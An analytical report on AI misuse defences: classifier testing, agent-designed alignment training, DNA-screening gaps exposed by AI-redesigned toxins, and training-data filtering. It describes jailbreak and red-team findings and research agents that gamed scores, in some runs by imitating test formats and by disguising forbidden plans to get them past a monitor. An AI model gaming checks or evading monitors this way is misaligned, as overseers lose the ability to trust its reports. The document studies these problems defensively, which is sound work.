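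NNSA couldn't share its secrets and Anthropic wouldn't share its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on synthetic conversations. Anthropic generated hundreds of test prompts from NNSA's examples and ran them through the classifier, and NNSA checked the results. The classifier caught 94.8% of the prompts about nuclear weapons and raised no false alarms, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%.

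All the errors were missed weapons prompts, so those three figures also imply that 5.2% of the weapons prompts equals 3.8% of the whole set. Nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were therefore about weapons, whereas Anthropic describes nuclear conversations as rare in real use. The test may have included only about a hundred harmless prompts, and a classifier that wrongly flags 3% of such prompts would have about a one in twenty chance of flagging none of them.

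Anthropic ran the classifier on a portion of Claude's real traffic at a time when events in the Middle East had put nuclear weapons in the news, and it wrongly flagged conversations that only discussed the news. Anthropic corrected these false alarms with a second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, giving it more context. The classifier also caught some deliberately harmful prompts from Anthropic's red team, whose members didn't know it was running.

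Anthropic concluded that the classifier works well in practice but did not report a detection or false-alarm rate for real traffic. A detection rate would be hard to measure because someone would have to find the misuse the classifier missed. A false-alarm rate only requires people to review what the classifier flagged, and it would have been more informative than the rate of zero from the synthetic test.

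### Blind spots inherited from the model

A classifier trained on a model's examples may miss the kinds of text that model doesn't generate. The risk is greater when models from the same family are used at every stage. In Anthropic's first system, a helpful-only model wrote the requests, the answers and many of the attacks, and Claude models were trained as the classifiers. Models also graded the testers' results against a list of points that usually appeared in the helpful-only model's answers.

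Some evidence supports the objection. When Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers on examples with fewer kinds of variation, those classifiers generally caught fewer unfamiliar attacks. The false alarms about the Middle East came from a gap in the harmless examples, since no model could have written conversations about events that hadn't happened yet.

A classifier can also recognise kinds of attack that its training examples don't contain. Sharma and colleagues tested the improved system on 5,681 attacks that used techniques they had left out of the training variations, and it blocked about 95% of them. But these attacks came partly from published techniques and partly from rewriting by language models, so they may have some of the same gaps as the training examples.

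Cunningham and colleagues also found that the probe and an external classifier agreed less about which jailbreak attempts looked harmful than two external classifiers did, even though all of them were trained on the same kind of data. Adding the probe therefore caught attacks that a second external classifier would have missed. Changing how a classifier works can evidently reduce shared errors, but it can't make up for a subject that is missing from all the training examples.

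Human testing answers the objection for disguises, because testers aren't limited to what Claude would write. They had thousands of hours and a financial reason to find something new, and they found many techniques. Cunningham and colleagues warn that relying on synthetic tests alone can produce a system that does well on those tests but badly elsewhere. Testers also found faults that no set of examples would have revealed. In the 2025 programme, one apparent universal jailbreak exploited a software error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer.

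They do much less to reveal missing subjects. Anthropic gave its testers eight or ten questions that the constitution already forbade and paid them to get answers. A tester who noticed a dangerous subject that the constitution didn't mention would have earned nothing for it. The grading wouldn't have helped either, because an answer would match few points on the grading list and score poorly if it described a harmful method that the helpful-only model never wrote about.

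To find missing subjects, a developer needs experts in the field to write the rules. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) did this for nuclear weapons, and its list is arguably a better answer to the blind-spot objection than any amount of jailbreaking. Having another developer's model write some of the examples would also help, although neither remedy is complete.

### Agents that design the training

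Classifiers work better against misuse than against unintended harm. They can block questions about nerve agents, but correcting an assistant that flatters its users or invents facts usually means retraining it. People normally devise the training methods, and testing them is slow.

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* that AI agents could take over much of this work. An alignment failure occurs when a model doesn't behave as its developers intend. The study, from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, assigned each of ten such failures to a team of five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8.

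Four other agents first surveyed the published research. Each of the five then read the survey, chose a method and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results. A monitor, also Claude Opus 4.8, checked the code against the rules. The agent then trained a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes on one processor, a separate program scored the result, and the agent posted it where the others could build on it. The agents repeated this process for up to 48 hours or until progress stopped. For most failures, the team tried 150 to 220 methods.

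The agents couldn't use test questions as training data, or copy answers from themselves or any larger model. Most methods therefore used text written by the small model being repaired, and the agents, which ran on a more capable model, decided how to use it.

Scores measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result each method closed:

gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

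A model that went from 0.6 to 0.8 on a test would have closed half its gap to 1.0. Each failure had three to five tests, and the agents worked to raise the geometric mean of the results. That mean is zero if any one test shows no improvement, so an agent had to make progress on all of them.

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed | Size of larger model in follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
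| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants | 96% | 2× |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false when pressured | 82% | 4.5× |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in material it reads | 79% | 2× |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with disguised harmful requests | 67% | 1.8× |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% | 2× |
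| Privacy violation | Reveals or acts on personal information improperly | 57% | 3.7× |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% | 4.7× |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% | 2.7× |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% | 2× |
| Sycophancy | Gives up a correct answer to agree with the user | 26% | 2× |

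For all ten failures, the leading method also improved results on a test that the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues then retrained larger models with the methods they had selected, and the gains persisted. For deception, a method developed on a model with 2 billion parameters worked on one with 9 billion. The larger models were still small by current standards.

Chen and colleagues also had a model hold conversations designed to provoke each failure and rate the worst behaviour from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst. The prompt-injection method lowered the rating from 8.7 to 2.1, but the deception method lowered it only from 7.5 to 5.7. That is 28% of the way to a perfect rating, compared with 82% on the tests the agents had worked on. A deception method from the middle of the rankings did just as well in these conversations as the top-ranked one.

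The range of tests also mattered. When Chen and colleagues scored each team on only one jailbreak test, the teams improved on that test but, on average, hardly at all on three others. Many of the teams' methods made the model refuse more, and the researchers had to reject them for over-refusal.

All ten winning methods also lowered scores for following instructions, and for five of the failures the drop was between 9.5 and 12 points. These still passed the study's check on general ability because its samples were too small to detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points. The paper acknowledges that the check rules out a collapse but doesn't establish that ability is unchanged.

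### Comparing the agents with human researchers

To compare the agents with people, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, covering seven of the ten failures. The researchers had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years, and all had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea. The team then implemented the ideas and tested them the same way as the agents' methods.

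After an average of 6.4 hours of searching, the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures. It closed 67% of the gap on jailbreaks, compared with 10% for the best human idea, and 26% on sycophancy, compared with 12%. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both improved the score and passed the check on ability.

Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The human researchers had to submit an idea without running it, so they couldn't fix a bad setting or drop an approach that failed, while the agents saw a score after every attempt. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 methods, and because scores vary by chance, the highest tends to be inflated by luck. It would be fairer to let people test and revise their ideas with the same equipment, or to compare their untested ideas with the agents' first attempts.

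The best ideas on deception suggest that the agents' proposals differed from the human researcher's more in refinement than in insight. Both the researcher and the agents proposed training the model to give the same honest answer with or without pressure. The agents added pairs of examples that were identical except for a false statement in one, so that the model would learn to correct falsehoods without contradicting everything.

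Chen and colleagues also started 30 runs from a human idea and compared them with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The results were similar, but people had chosen the failures and the tests in both cases. Chen and colleagues suggest that people build the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine those methods. Cost favours this arrangement, since an agent used about $4 an hour in model fees, excluding computing for the training, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

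### Cheating, and failures without a test

Agents trying to raise a score may look for shortcuts. A second monitor reviewed the record of every run afterwards and confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. In others, it imitated a test's format in its training data or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. Only one of the 39, a lucky rerun, ranked in the top three for the failure it targeted, and none was among the reported methods.

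The blind-spot objection applies here too, because the same model ran the agents and confirmed the cheating. The 2.4% excludes any trick that Claude Opus 4.8 wouldn't recognise as cheating. Chen and colleagues add that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that an agent with a stronger drive for reward might tamper with the scoring.

They also tested whether an existing model could help align a more capable successor. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. The best attempt used about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap on an automated audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Claude Opus 4.8 after Anthropic's full training. Sonnet 5 had an advantage because it could repeatedly adjust its data to suit that audit, and the result covers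 only the ten failures.

All of this depends on having a test that gives agents a score to improve, and a failure that is new, or was too rare in earlier models to be worth measuring, won't have one. Chen and colleagues propose training a model to forecast such failures from a new model's training, its abilities and the faults of its predecessors. The forecaster would learn from past generations of models, since developers already know which faults appeared in each successor. It would probably do best on faults that resemble old ones, so someone would still have to look for other kinds.

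## Biological misuse: using the same tools to find and close gaps

Anthropic's agents could improve any behaviour that came with a score, but researchers have no safe way to score most biological misuse. To check whether a model's instructions for a weapon work, they would have to build the weapon. Steph Guerra of the think tank RAND says in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), "You can't test biology end to end." Researchers can still test the barriers along the way, for instance by checking whether a safeguard catches a dangerous design that nobody intends to make.

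A language model might explain laboratory work to someone who shouldn't be doing it. A protein design tool, which learns from known proteins and proposes new ones, might produce a harmful design. Microsoft's Paraphrase Project, the best-documented case of finding and closing a gap, involved protein design tools.

### What DNA suppliers check

Proteins carry out most of the functions of living cells. Some are toxins, and others help viruses infect people. Each protein is a chain of amino acids, and a gene is the stretch of DNA that specifies the chain. A design tool produces only text, so a researcher who wants the actual protein usually orders the DNA from a company that makes it and ships it within days. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2024) call this step a choke point in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, because it is where a digital design becomes physical.

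In synthesis screening, DNA suppliers check orders for dangerous sequences. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, introduced its first screening measures in 2009, and the US health department issued recommendations in 2010, according to EBRC's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Ecosystem* (2025).

*Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* (2026) describes how suppliers screen orders for synthetic DNA. Software compares each ordered sequence, and the protein it would produce, with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If the resemblance passes a threshold, the supplier reviews the order. The supplier also checks who the customer is, whether the institution is legitimate and whether the stated purpose makes sense. A vaccine laboratory may have good reason to order part of a virus, so a match alone isn't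 enough reason to refuse an order.

This comparison relies on a dangerous protein looking like one already in the database. But what a protein does depends largely on its folded shape, and different chains can fold into similar shapes. Design tools are good at finding such chains, which helps scientists who want a sturdier enzyme or a better drug. It might also let someone rewrite a toxin until the software no longer recognised it. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* (2025) compares this to paraphrasing a sentence so that the words change but the meaning doesn't.

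### From a small test to a worldwide patch

Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, began to worry about this in 2023, while preparing for a workshop on AI safety in protein design. He and Bruce Wittmann, a Microsoft scientist, used openly available design tools to generate variants of one well-known toxin, then asked DNA suppliers to run the variants through their screening software. Microsoft names two suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, but The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, counts four companies. Up to 100% of the variants went undetected, according to eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* (2025).

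Horvitz and Wittmann described the result in a technical report dated 27 October 2023. According to The Tech, the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council read it at the workshop and advised them not to distribute it.

They treated the problem like a newly discovered software flaw. A security researcher who finds one normally tells the people who can fix it and publishes only after they have had time to do so. Horvitz consulted Microsoft's security staff and adopted a procedure modelled on the emergency response teams that handle these flaws. AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) reports that the researchers told the gene synthesis consortium and biosecurity experts in federal agencies. The researchers also brought in the makers of screening software.

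The team found it difficult to decide whom else to tell. Jake Beal, a scientist at RTX BBN Technologies, which makes one of the screening tools, asked how dangerous the information was and who could safely have it. The team reasoned that anyone with the tools and expertise to repeat the experiment within a few hours already knew enough to be included, and that others didn't need to hear about it yet.

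The enlarged team then ran a much bigger test. It generated roughly 76,000 designs based on 72 harmful proteins and ran them through four screening tools, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* (2025). Some members played the attacker and others the defender, so that each round revealed what the software still missed. Over ten months they produced a patch that went to DNA suppliers around the world, as Horvitz explains in Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat* (2025).

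Before the patches, the tools flagged nearly all of the 72 proteins in their original form but were unreliable on the redesigned versions. The worst of the four tools missed more than 75% of the potential toxins. After the patches, the tools caught an average of 97% of the designs that the team considered most likely to work.

That is a large improvement, but the figures aren't a clean before-and-after comparison. The "up to 100%" comes from a single toxin, the 75% from the worst tool, and the 97% from an average over all the tools. The 97% also excludes designs that the team thought less likely to work. Science News says that the patched software missed about 3% of variants, but that is true only of those the team thought more likely to work. A supplier doesn't normally run every tool on every order, so its detection rate depends on the tool it has chosen and may be above or below the average.

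A patch also does nothing at a company that doesn't screen its orders. *How to secure the DNA supply chain*, from the US policy institute IFP, estimates that roughly 80% of commercial suppliers would have to screen to reduce the risk meaningfully.

### Whether the designs would work

The team did not make any of the proteins. They used computer predictions to judge which designs were likely to keep the original protein's function, so the study shows that the software missed the designs but not that the designs were dangerous.

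This affects how to read the 97%. The team measured

P(flagged | predicted to work)

but the public's safety depends on

P(flagged | actually works).

The two are equal only if the software catches designs wrongly predicted to work as often as it catches designs that really would work. The patched software is better than it looks if most of the 3% that escaped would do nothing in a cell, but worse if it also misses working designs that were predicted to fail.

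Testing the designs experimentally would settle the question, but it would require making new toxins. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist at Johns Hopkins University, says in WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* (2025) that laboratory work would be an important reality check, though treaties against biological weapons might prohibit it.

As a partial substitute, researchers tested the same approach on harmless proteins. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler et al., 2026) cites this work as evidence that the design tools tested may not be good enough to change a protein so much that it escapes detection by the patched software while keeping it working. This is reassuring because it suggests that the designs most likely to escape are also among the least likely to work. But it doesn't prove the same for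 every toxin, and a better design tool could change the result.

The 2026 paper also tested the patched tools on a harder task, with less of each design to work with. Two of the four tools performed well without further changes. One of the others missed too many harmful designs and the other flagged too many harmless ones, but upgraded versions of both did better. In one of the harder conditions, scores still ranged from about 0.5 to 0.8, on a scale where 1 means every label was right and 0 means they were no better than chance.

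The researchers built this test from designs that at least three of the four tools had already caught in the earlier study. It therefore shows how well the tools continue to detect threats they can recognise, but reveals little about the designs they missed the first time.

Turning even a working design into a weapon would be difficult. Natalio Krasnogor, a professor of synthetic biology at Newcastle University, points out in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on strengthening biosecurity screening* (2025) that producing enough of a working toxin takes expertise, equipment, time and money. Some of the designs may be too hard to make. He still considers the risk serious and wants action before further advances make production cheaper.

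Attempts also seem to be rare. James Diggans, head of biosecurity at Twist Bioscience, told reporters that the company had referred orders to law enforcement fewer than five times in ten years. This is useful evidence about the orders Twist noticed, but the study had just shown that the kind of software Twist uses could miss some.

Other scientists objected to how Microsoft presented the work. In heise's *Study* (2025), Jens Meiler of Vanderbilt University says the presentation wrongly suggests that protein designers had ignored the problem, which they had been working on for two or three years. Clara Schoeder of the University of Leipzig criticises the reliance on computer predictions and warns that overly strict rules could delay legitimate work, such as vaccines based on viral sequences. A false alarm in DNA screening hinders legitimate work just as a chatbot's over-refusal does, but the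 researcher may wait weeks for a permit instead of rephrasing a question.

The makers of the screening software also had an interest in the outcome. Staff from RTX BBN, Battelle and Aclid, which supply such tools, helped write the *Science* paper, as did staff from Twist and Integrated DNA Technologies. It made sense to include them because they could fix the problem, but it means the reported improvement comes partly from companies evaluating their own products.

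### How far the tools examined themselves

The models of concern in this project were the protein design tools, which were used for only one of the four tasks, generating the attacks. Horvitz foresaw the misuse, scientists worked out why the software had missed the designs, and the software's makers repaired it. A protein design tool couldn't have done those three tasks because it produces protein sequences and can't describe who might misuse them.

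The tools were still essential, because no red team could have written 76,000 plausible designs by hand. The defenders could practise on these designs, and Microsoft says the team trained updated detection algorithms to catch new variants. OpenAI used GPT-Red in a similar way, turning its attacks into training material for GPT-5.6.

OpenAI retrained the model that was attacked, whereas the design tools can still do everything they could in 2023. Developers cannot recall an open-source tool, because anyone may already have a copy. Restricting the tools would also have kept them from the many scientists who use them for medicine. Screening avoids both problems by leaving the design stage open and checking DNA orders instead.

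This defence will probably weaken as design tools improve. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (2026) suggests that screening may keep credible pandemic agents out of most people's reach for many years, but predicts that advances in protein design will gradually undermine it. Wittmann and colleagues likewise say that a tool that could design working proteins with almost no resemblance to natural ones would defeat today's screening software. They think current tools mostly can't do this.

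The proposed replacement is software that predicts what a protein does, regardless of what its sequence resembles. *Beyond sequence similarity* (2026) argues that this is feasible because working proteins have to obey physical and chemical constraints that a model can learn. It recommends starting with toxins, the easiest case. *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* (2026) expects the new screening to need the same kind of AI that threatens the old screening, which would bring it closer to self-examination. According to Wittmann and colleagues, no function-based screening system is ready for use.

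### The Biosecurity Agent

DNA screening can't help when the dangerous output is advice. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers block such advice with a filter. Meng and Zhang (2025), in *A Biosecurity Agent for Lifecycle LLM Biosecurity Alignment*, combine a filter with three other safeguards for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. The researchers, at Imperial College London and Princeton, built the safeguards using STELLA, a separate AI agent system.

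The first stage removes risky material from training data by searching for keywords. On a large collection of coronavirus papers, the shortest keyword list removed 0.46% of the records, a middle list 20.87% and the longest 70.40%, so broadening the list quickly removes legitimate science. These figures don't measure whether a model trained on the remaining records would be safer, but experiments on removing biological training data test this directly.

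The second stage trains the model to prefer safe answers. Each training example contains a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one. The method, called direct preference optimisation, minimises

−log σ(*β* × (*Δ*⁺ − *Δ*⁻))

where *Δ*⁺ is how much training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer, *Δ*⁻ is the same for the rejected answer, *β* controls how strongly the difference counts, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The value falls as the model comes to favour the preferred answer more than it did before training.

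At the third stage, filters check the user's request and the model's answer. Meng and Zhang tested three levels of strictness on 60 prompts, half harmful and half safe. The table converts their rates into counts.

| Filter setting | Harmful prompts blocked (of 30) | Safe prompts blocked (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 13 | 1 |
| Middle | 18 | 2 |
| Strict | 22 | 13 |

The strict setting caught four more harmful prompts than the middle one, but it also blocked 11 more safe ones. It still missed eight of the 30 harmful prompts.

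In the fourth stage, an automated attacker rewrites its prompts in response to earlier results. Each successful attack becomes a new filter rule and a new training example for the model. This stage is the most similar to GPT-Red, and it creates a cycle of testing and updating the safeguards that can continue after release.

The main result is mostly due to the second stage, preference training. Before it, 59.7% of harmful prompts got an answer past the filters to the user. Afterwards, 3.0% did, which met Meng and Zhang's goal of less than 5%.

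There are several reasons to treat the 3.0% cautiously. The paper doesn't give the size of the "expanded adversarial set" it comes from. By the usual formula, the intervals imply about 560 prompts before training (55.6–63.7%) and about 280 afterwards (1.0–5.0%), so the two rates may come from different sets of prompts. On a separate set of 60 prompts, the same training cut successful attacks only from 30% to 10%, a threefold reduction instead of a twentyfold one.

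The fourth stage has a similar problem. The abstract reports that the automated attacker achieved no successful jailbreaks, but the results for that stage show the 3.0% rate again. Even if the attacker had failed in 100 out of 100 attempts, the true success rate could still be 2% or 3%.

The scoring also records only whether an answer reached the user. It takes a biologist to judge whether the answer would have helped anyone do harm. OpenAI had the same difficulty with human testers. *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) explains that most expert red-teamers can't judge whether a biological answer is harmful, and most biologists don't know how to break a model's safeguards, so OpenAI pairs them for the most demanding tests.

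Meng and Zhang acknowledge that some of their tests were small, and they call for independent replication on public test sets. They also studied only text, so their work doesn't cover the kind of design tools Horvitz worried about. Their results suggest that combining safeguards can help protect a small model from 2024, but they are weak evidence about how well the same combination would protect a much more capable one.

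### Giving defenders access to biological models

Finding gaps is only useful if somebody can close them. In April 2026 OpenAI introduced GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model for research in biology and medicine, and in May it announced a programme to give defenders access to the model. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* (2026) says the company will pay for approved developers to use GPT-Rosalind and help them launch tools for screening, early detection, modelling epidemics and preparing for pandemics. The programme also extends access to selected public health and biodefence teams in the US and allied governments.

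One of the first participants, Fourth Eon Biosecurity, works on the problem the Paraphrase Project left open. It builds software to screen DNA orders by function, including orders for novel designs. Its chief scientist said the company was excited to test GPT-Rosalind in that work. The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is examining whether such tools can help scientists choose better candidates for medical treatments. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccines, hopes to develop vaccines faster.

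The programme is a form of capability restriction, since OpenAI gives the strongest biological abilities only to people it has vetted and answers everyone else more cautiously. OpenAI's June 2026 action plan, *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age*, adds that the company can monitor partners' use and narrow or withdraw their access. The plan also rules out using the models to design or troubleshoot dangerous gain-of-function research (experiments that could make a pathogen more harmful).

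The plan has five parts: access for defenders, medical countermeasures (such as vaccines and treatments), early warning, diagnosis and response, and measurement of the results. These are aims, and neither document reports that GPT-Rosalind has caught a dangerous order, sped up the development of a vaccine or improved the response to an outbreak. The partners describe what they intend to try or are beginning to examine. The action plan calls for measurements that "distinguish promising demonstrations from validated progress", but the programme had not yet published a demonstration.

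A fair test would give two groups of specialists the same screening task, one group with GPT-Rosalind and the other with its usual tools, and compare how many hidden threats each group found and how many harmless orders it flagged. The Paraphrase Project's designs would be suitable test material, if the makers of DNA screening software can get permission to use them.

Red Queen Bio has a more ambitious plan. It says it will work with leading AI developers to map the biological threats that AI could create, then prepare medical countermeasures before anyone carries out an attack. It combines frontier models, automated laboratories and reinforcement learning. The founders of HelixNano, a biotechnology company, started Red Queen Bio after working with OpenAI and seeing models invent what they called genuinely new laboratory methods. They worried that a model able to design drugs might also design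 viruses.

The founders call their approach "defensive co-scaling". They argue that biological risk grows with AI's abilities while government budgets for biodefence stay fairly flat, so defence will fall behind unless it draws on the same technology and money as AI. They also doubt that anyone can build purely defensive abilities first, because those abilities depend on general ones.

Defenders have good reason to use the latest models, because with an older model they would miss any threat that only the newer one can suggest. But better models don't necessarily speed up the whole defence. A countermeasure still has to go through laboratory work, trials and manufacturing, and computing power shortens some of these steps much more than others. In its launch announcement, Red Queen Bio promised a publication on the laboratory methods but gave no results showing that a threat map had led to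 a working countermeasure.

OpenAI has a financial interest in this work. It led the $15 million investment that launched Red Queen Bio, so it stands to gain if the company does well. GPT-Rosalind is its own product, and partners who build their tools around it may become paying customers. In the 2025 article, OpenAI predicted that safety and security services would "pencil out for investors" and said it would actively help accelerate this. It is also one of the companies whose models create the risk. In July 2025 it began treating its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology. Its rules call for extra safeguards at that level because such a model could meaningfully help a novice create a biological threat.

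Despite these concerns, the programmes may be sincere and may work. The company that builds a model has early access to it and can pay for defences, and public money might arrive too late. The concerns are still a reason to want outside evaluation, but few outsiders can provide it. The Irish Times names Red Queen Bio as one of the specialists that AI companies often hire to assess biological risk. Any assessment it made of OpenAI's models would come from a company that OpenAI had helped to fund.

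### The danger of writing threats down

A list of biological threats can help both defenders and attackers because it saves them the work of identifying the threats. Biosecurity specialists call such knowledge an information hazard. Any developer who asks a model to foresee its own biological misuse faces this problem. A fully completed NIST threat profile, for example, could serve as a plan for the attack it describes.

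The Paraphrase Project's researchers dealt with this by publishing their findings in *Science* after the patches had gone out and withholding some of the data and software (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, 2025). Anyone who wants the withheld material must apply to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit in Geneva, which decides who has a legitimate need for it. Horvitz says that no scientific publication had used this arrangement before. The 2026 follow-up uses it too.

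Researchers previously tended either to publish their findings or to withhold them. WBHM describes an earlier team that used a drug-design model to propose molecules resembling nerve agents, then withheld the structures and published only a warning. Withholding the details protected the public but left other scientists with little to check or build on. Controlled access lets some scientists check and build on such work.

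The arrangement isn't fully independent, because one of the initiative's staff, Tessa Alexanian, helped write the *Science* paper. Controlled access also slows ordinary scientific criticism. Anyone who suspects that the 97% is too high has to persuade the initiative to grant them access before they can look at the evidence. Suppliers in countries with few links to the initiative may find it harder to get access than well-known Western companies do.

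Publication was easier to justify in this case because the defenders had a fix they could send out as a software update. A medical threat may have no quick remedy. If Red Queen Bio's models identified a plausible new pathogen, the company might need years to develop a vaccine, and the description of the pathogen would be dangerous the whole time. A list of a hundred such threats would be more dangerous still, especially if only five ever got a countermeasure. For this kind of work, the delay between finding a threat and having a defence against it matters more than the number of threats the model can find.

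Critics raised related concerns when Red Queen Bio launched. One feared that the work could involve gain-of-function research. He accepted that such research might be justified if done responsibly to develop vaccines, but said it would require great openness, secure laboratories and computers, and firm limits on what AI models could do there automatically. He complained that the company had told the public too little about its plans and hadn't answered the main questions.

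Others defended it. One pointed out that the critic had offered no evidence of unreasonable work, and accepted that projects trying to reduce the danger could justify some risk, though he wasn't sure how much. Another argued that the founders attracted hostility only because they had spoken openly about a danger they could have ignored. He wanted far more automated biodefence, but admitted that a misaligned AI might take over the laboratories that provided it.

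The critic's demand for openness conflicts with the need for secrecy, since a company can't prove that its threat map is safe by publishing it. It could still publish its safety rules, the kinds of experiment it refuses to do, who inspects its laboratories and how it controls access to the map. None of these would help an attacker much. The US nuclear agency similarly gave Anthropic signs of a worrying conversation to use in its classifier, without revealing the agency's secrets.

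It would also help to decide the map's purpose beforehand. Horvitz and Wittmann began with one possible gap, tested it, and stopped to arrange a repair before going further. A model told to list every biological threat it can has no such stopping point, and its developer may end up storing thousands of ideas that no defender asked for. Asking about a particular safeguard, such as one supplier's screening software, produces a shorter list for people who can act on it.

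## Capability restriction: what removing knowledge or limiting access achieves

Developers can try to keep a model from giving attackers dangerous information, mainly by filtering that information out of the training data, making the model unlearn it after training, or limiting access to the model. All three methods require deciding what is dangerous, and developers now give much of that work to language models.

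### Filtering the training data

Removing text about a subject from a model's training data should prevent the model from learning some facts about that subject. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. One model was trained on unfiltered text and the others on text with dual-use biology removed.

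To build the filter, the researchers had a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, list key terms from 24,453 scientific documents related to biological threats. Ordinary software then searched the training data and flagged every document containing two or more of those terms, about 8% of the total. For one model, the researchers deleted all the flagged documents. For another, a small classifier checked the flagged documents from the final phase of training and cleared a little under half of them for use. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

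The researchers measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test that uses questions about harmless biology as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. The test is flawed because always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a harder version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models scored near chance on the harder version. Filtering did not measurably lower their scores on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading, but O'Brien and colleagues warn that removing so much text may have effects that standard tests miss.

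Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it on whatever the developer left out, so the more important result is that the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of such training, on about 300 million tokens. That is more than ten times what models with safeguards added after training could withstand. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps isn't very much in absolute terms. They think obtaining good training text may be the real obstacle for an attacker, since producing a harmless stand-in for that text, together with its tests, cost them more than $200,000.

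Filtering had much less effect when the models were given the missing knowledge. The filtered models answered well when they were shown a summary of a paper that contained the answer. An assistant that can search the web may therefore find the knowledge its developer removed, though a person who can find the right paper could also read it without the assistant.

At Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, filtered for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They trained pairs of models on the same number of documents, with and without the harmful ones. Accuracy on questions about dangerous knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. The team calls this a 33% reduction because it counts only the part of the score above the 25% that guessing would achieve:

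(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 0.33

The filtered model retained two-thirds of the measurable targeted knowledge. At the chosen setting, it showed no significant loss in general knowledge, science, mathematics, code or prose. But the unfiltered model had so little of the targeted knowledge that the experiment is weak evidence of how filtering would affect a much stronger model. The team also didn't test whether further training would restore the lost knowledge.

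To choose a filter, Chen, Tucker and colleagues had language models write harmful and harmless documents, then compared several classifiers on them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working from written rules, did best, but it was too expensive to run on the whole training set, so they used it to recheck what a smaller classifier had flagged. A model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the dangerous questions than one trained with no filter at all. They suspect that real training documents differ from the synthetic ones. Anthropic's nuclear classifier had a similar problem with news about the Middle East. In both cases, tests written by models failed to reveal a problem that appeared with real text.

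### Removing words instead of documents

If a long article on food contains one sentence about salmonella, deleting the article from the training data loses everything else in it, but keeping it lets the model learn that sentence. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. In models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, they aimed to remove knowledge of medicine, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while preserving knowledge of biology, the most closely related field.

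The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Filtering whole documents was less effective, with an equivalent of about one-thirtieth of the computing power. The effect of filtering grew with the size of the model, which is encouraging because developers would want to use the method on models far larger than these. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored about as well as random guessing. They did slightly worse in biology and no worse in other subjects.

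The results on further training are less encouraging for large models. Relative to the amount of text in their original training, larger models needed less new text to relearn medicine, whichever method the researchers had used. Filtering still held up better than unlearning medicine after training. At the largest size, the model trained without medical tokens needed 13 times as much text to relearn medicine as the unlearned model, and the one trained without medical documents needed 1.5 times as much.

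In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, written for the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black report that a specialised biological model also regained part of the knowledge its developers had filtered out, although the gain on data held back for testing wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.10). They recommend that developers verify who uses powerful biological models and that policymakers protect new datasets on dangerous pathogens. They argue for protecting data partly because of what it costs to produce. They estimate that AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, cost about $1 million to train, while the database it learned from cost about $12 billion and took decades to assemble.

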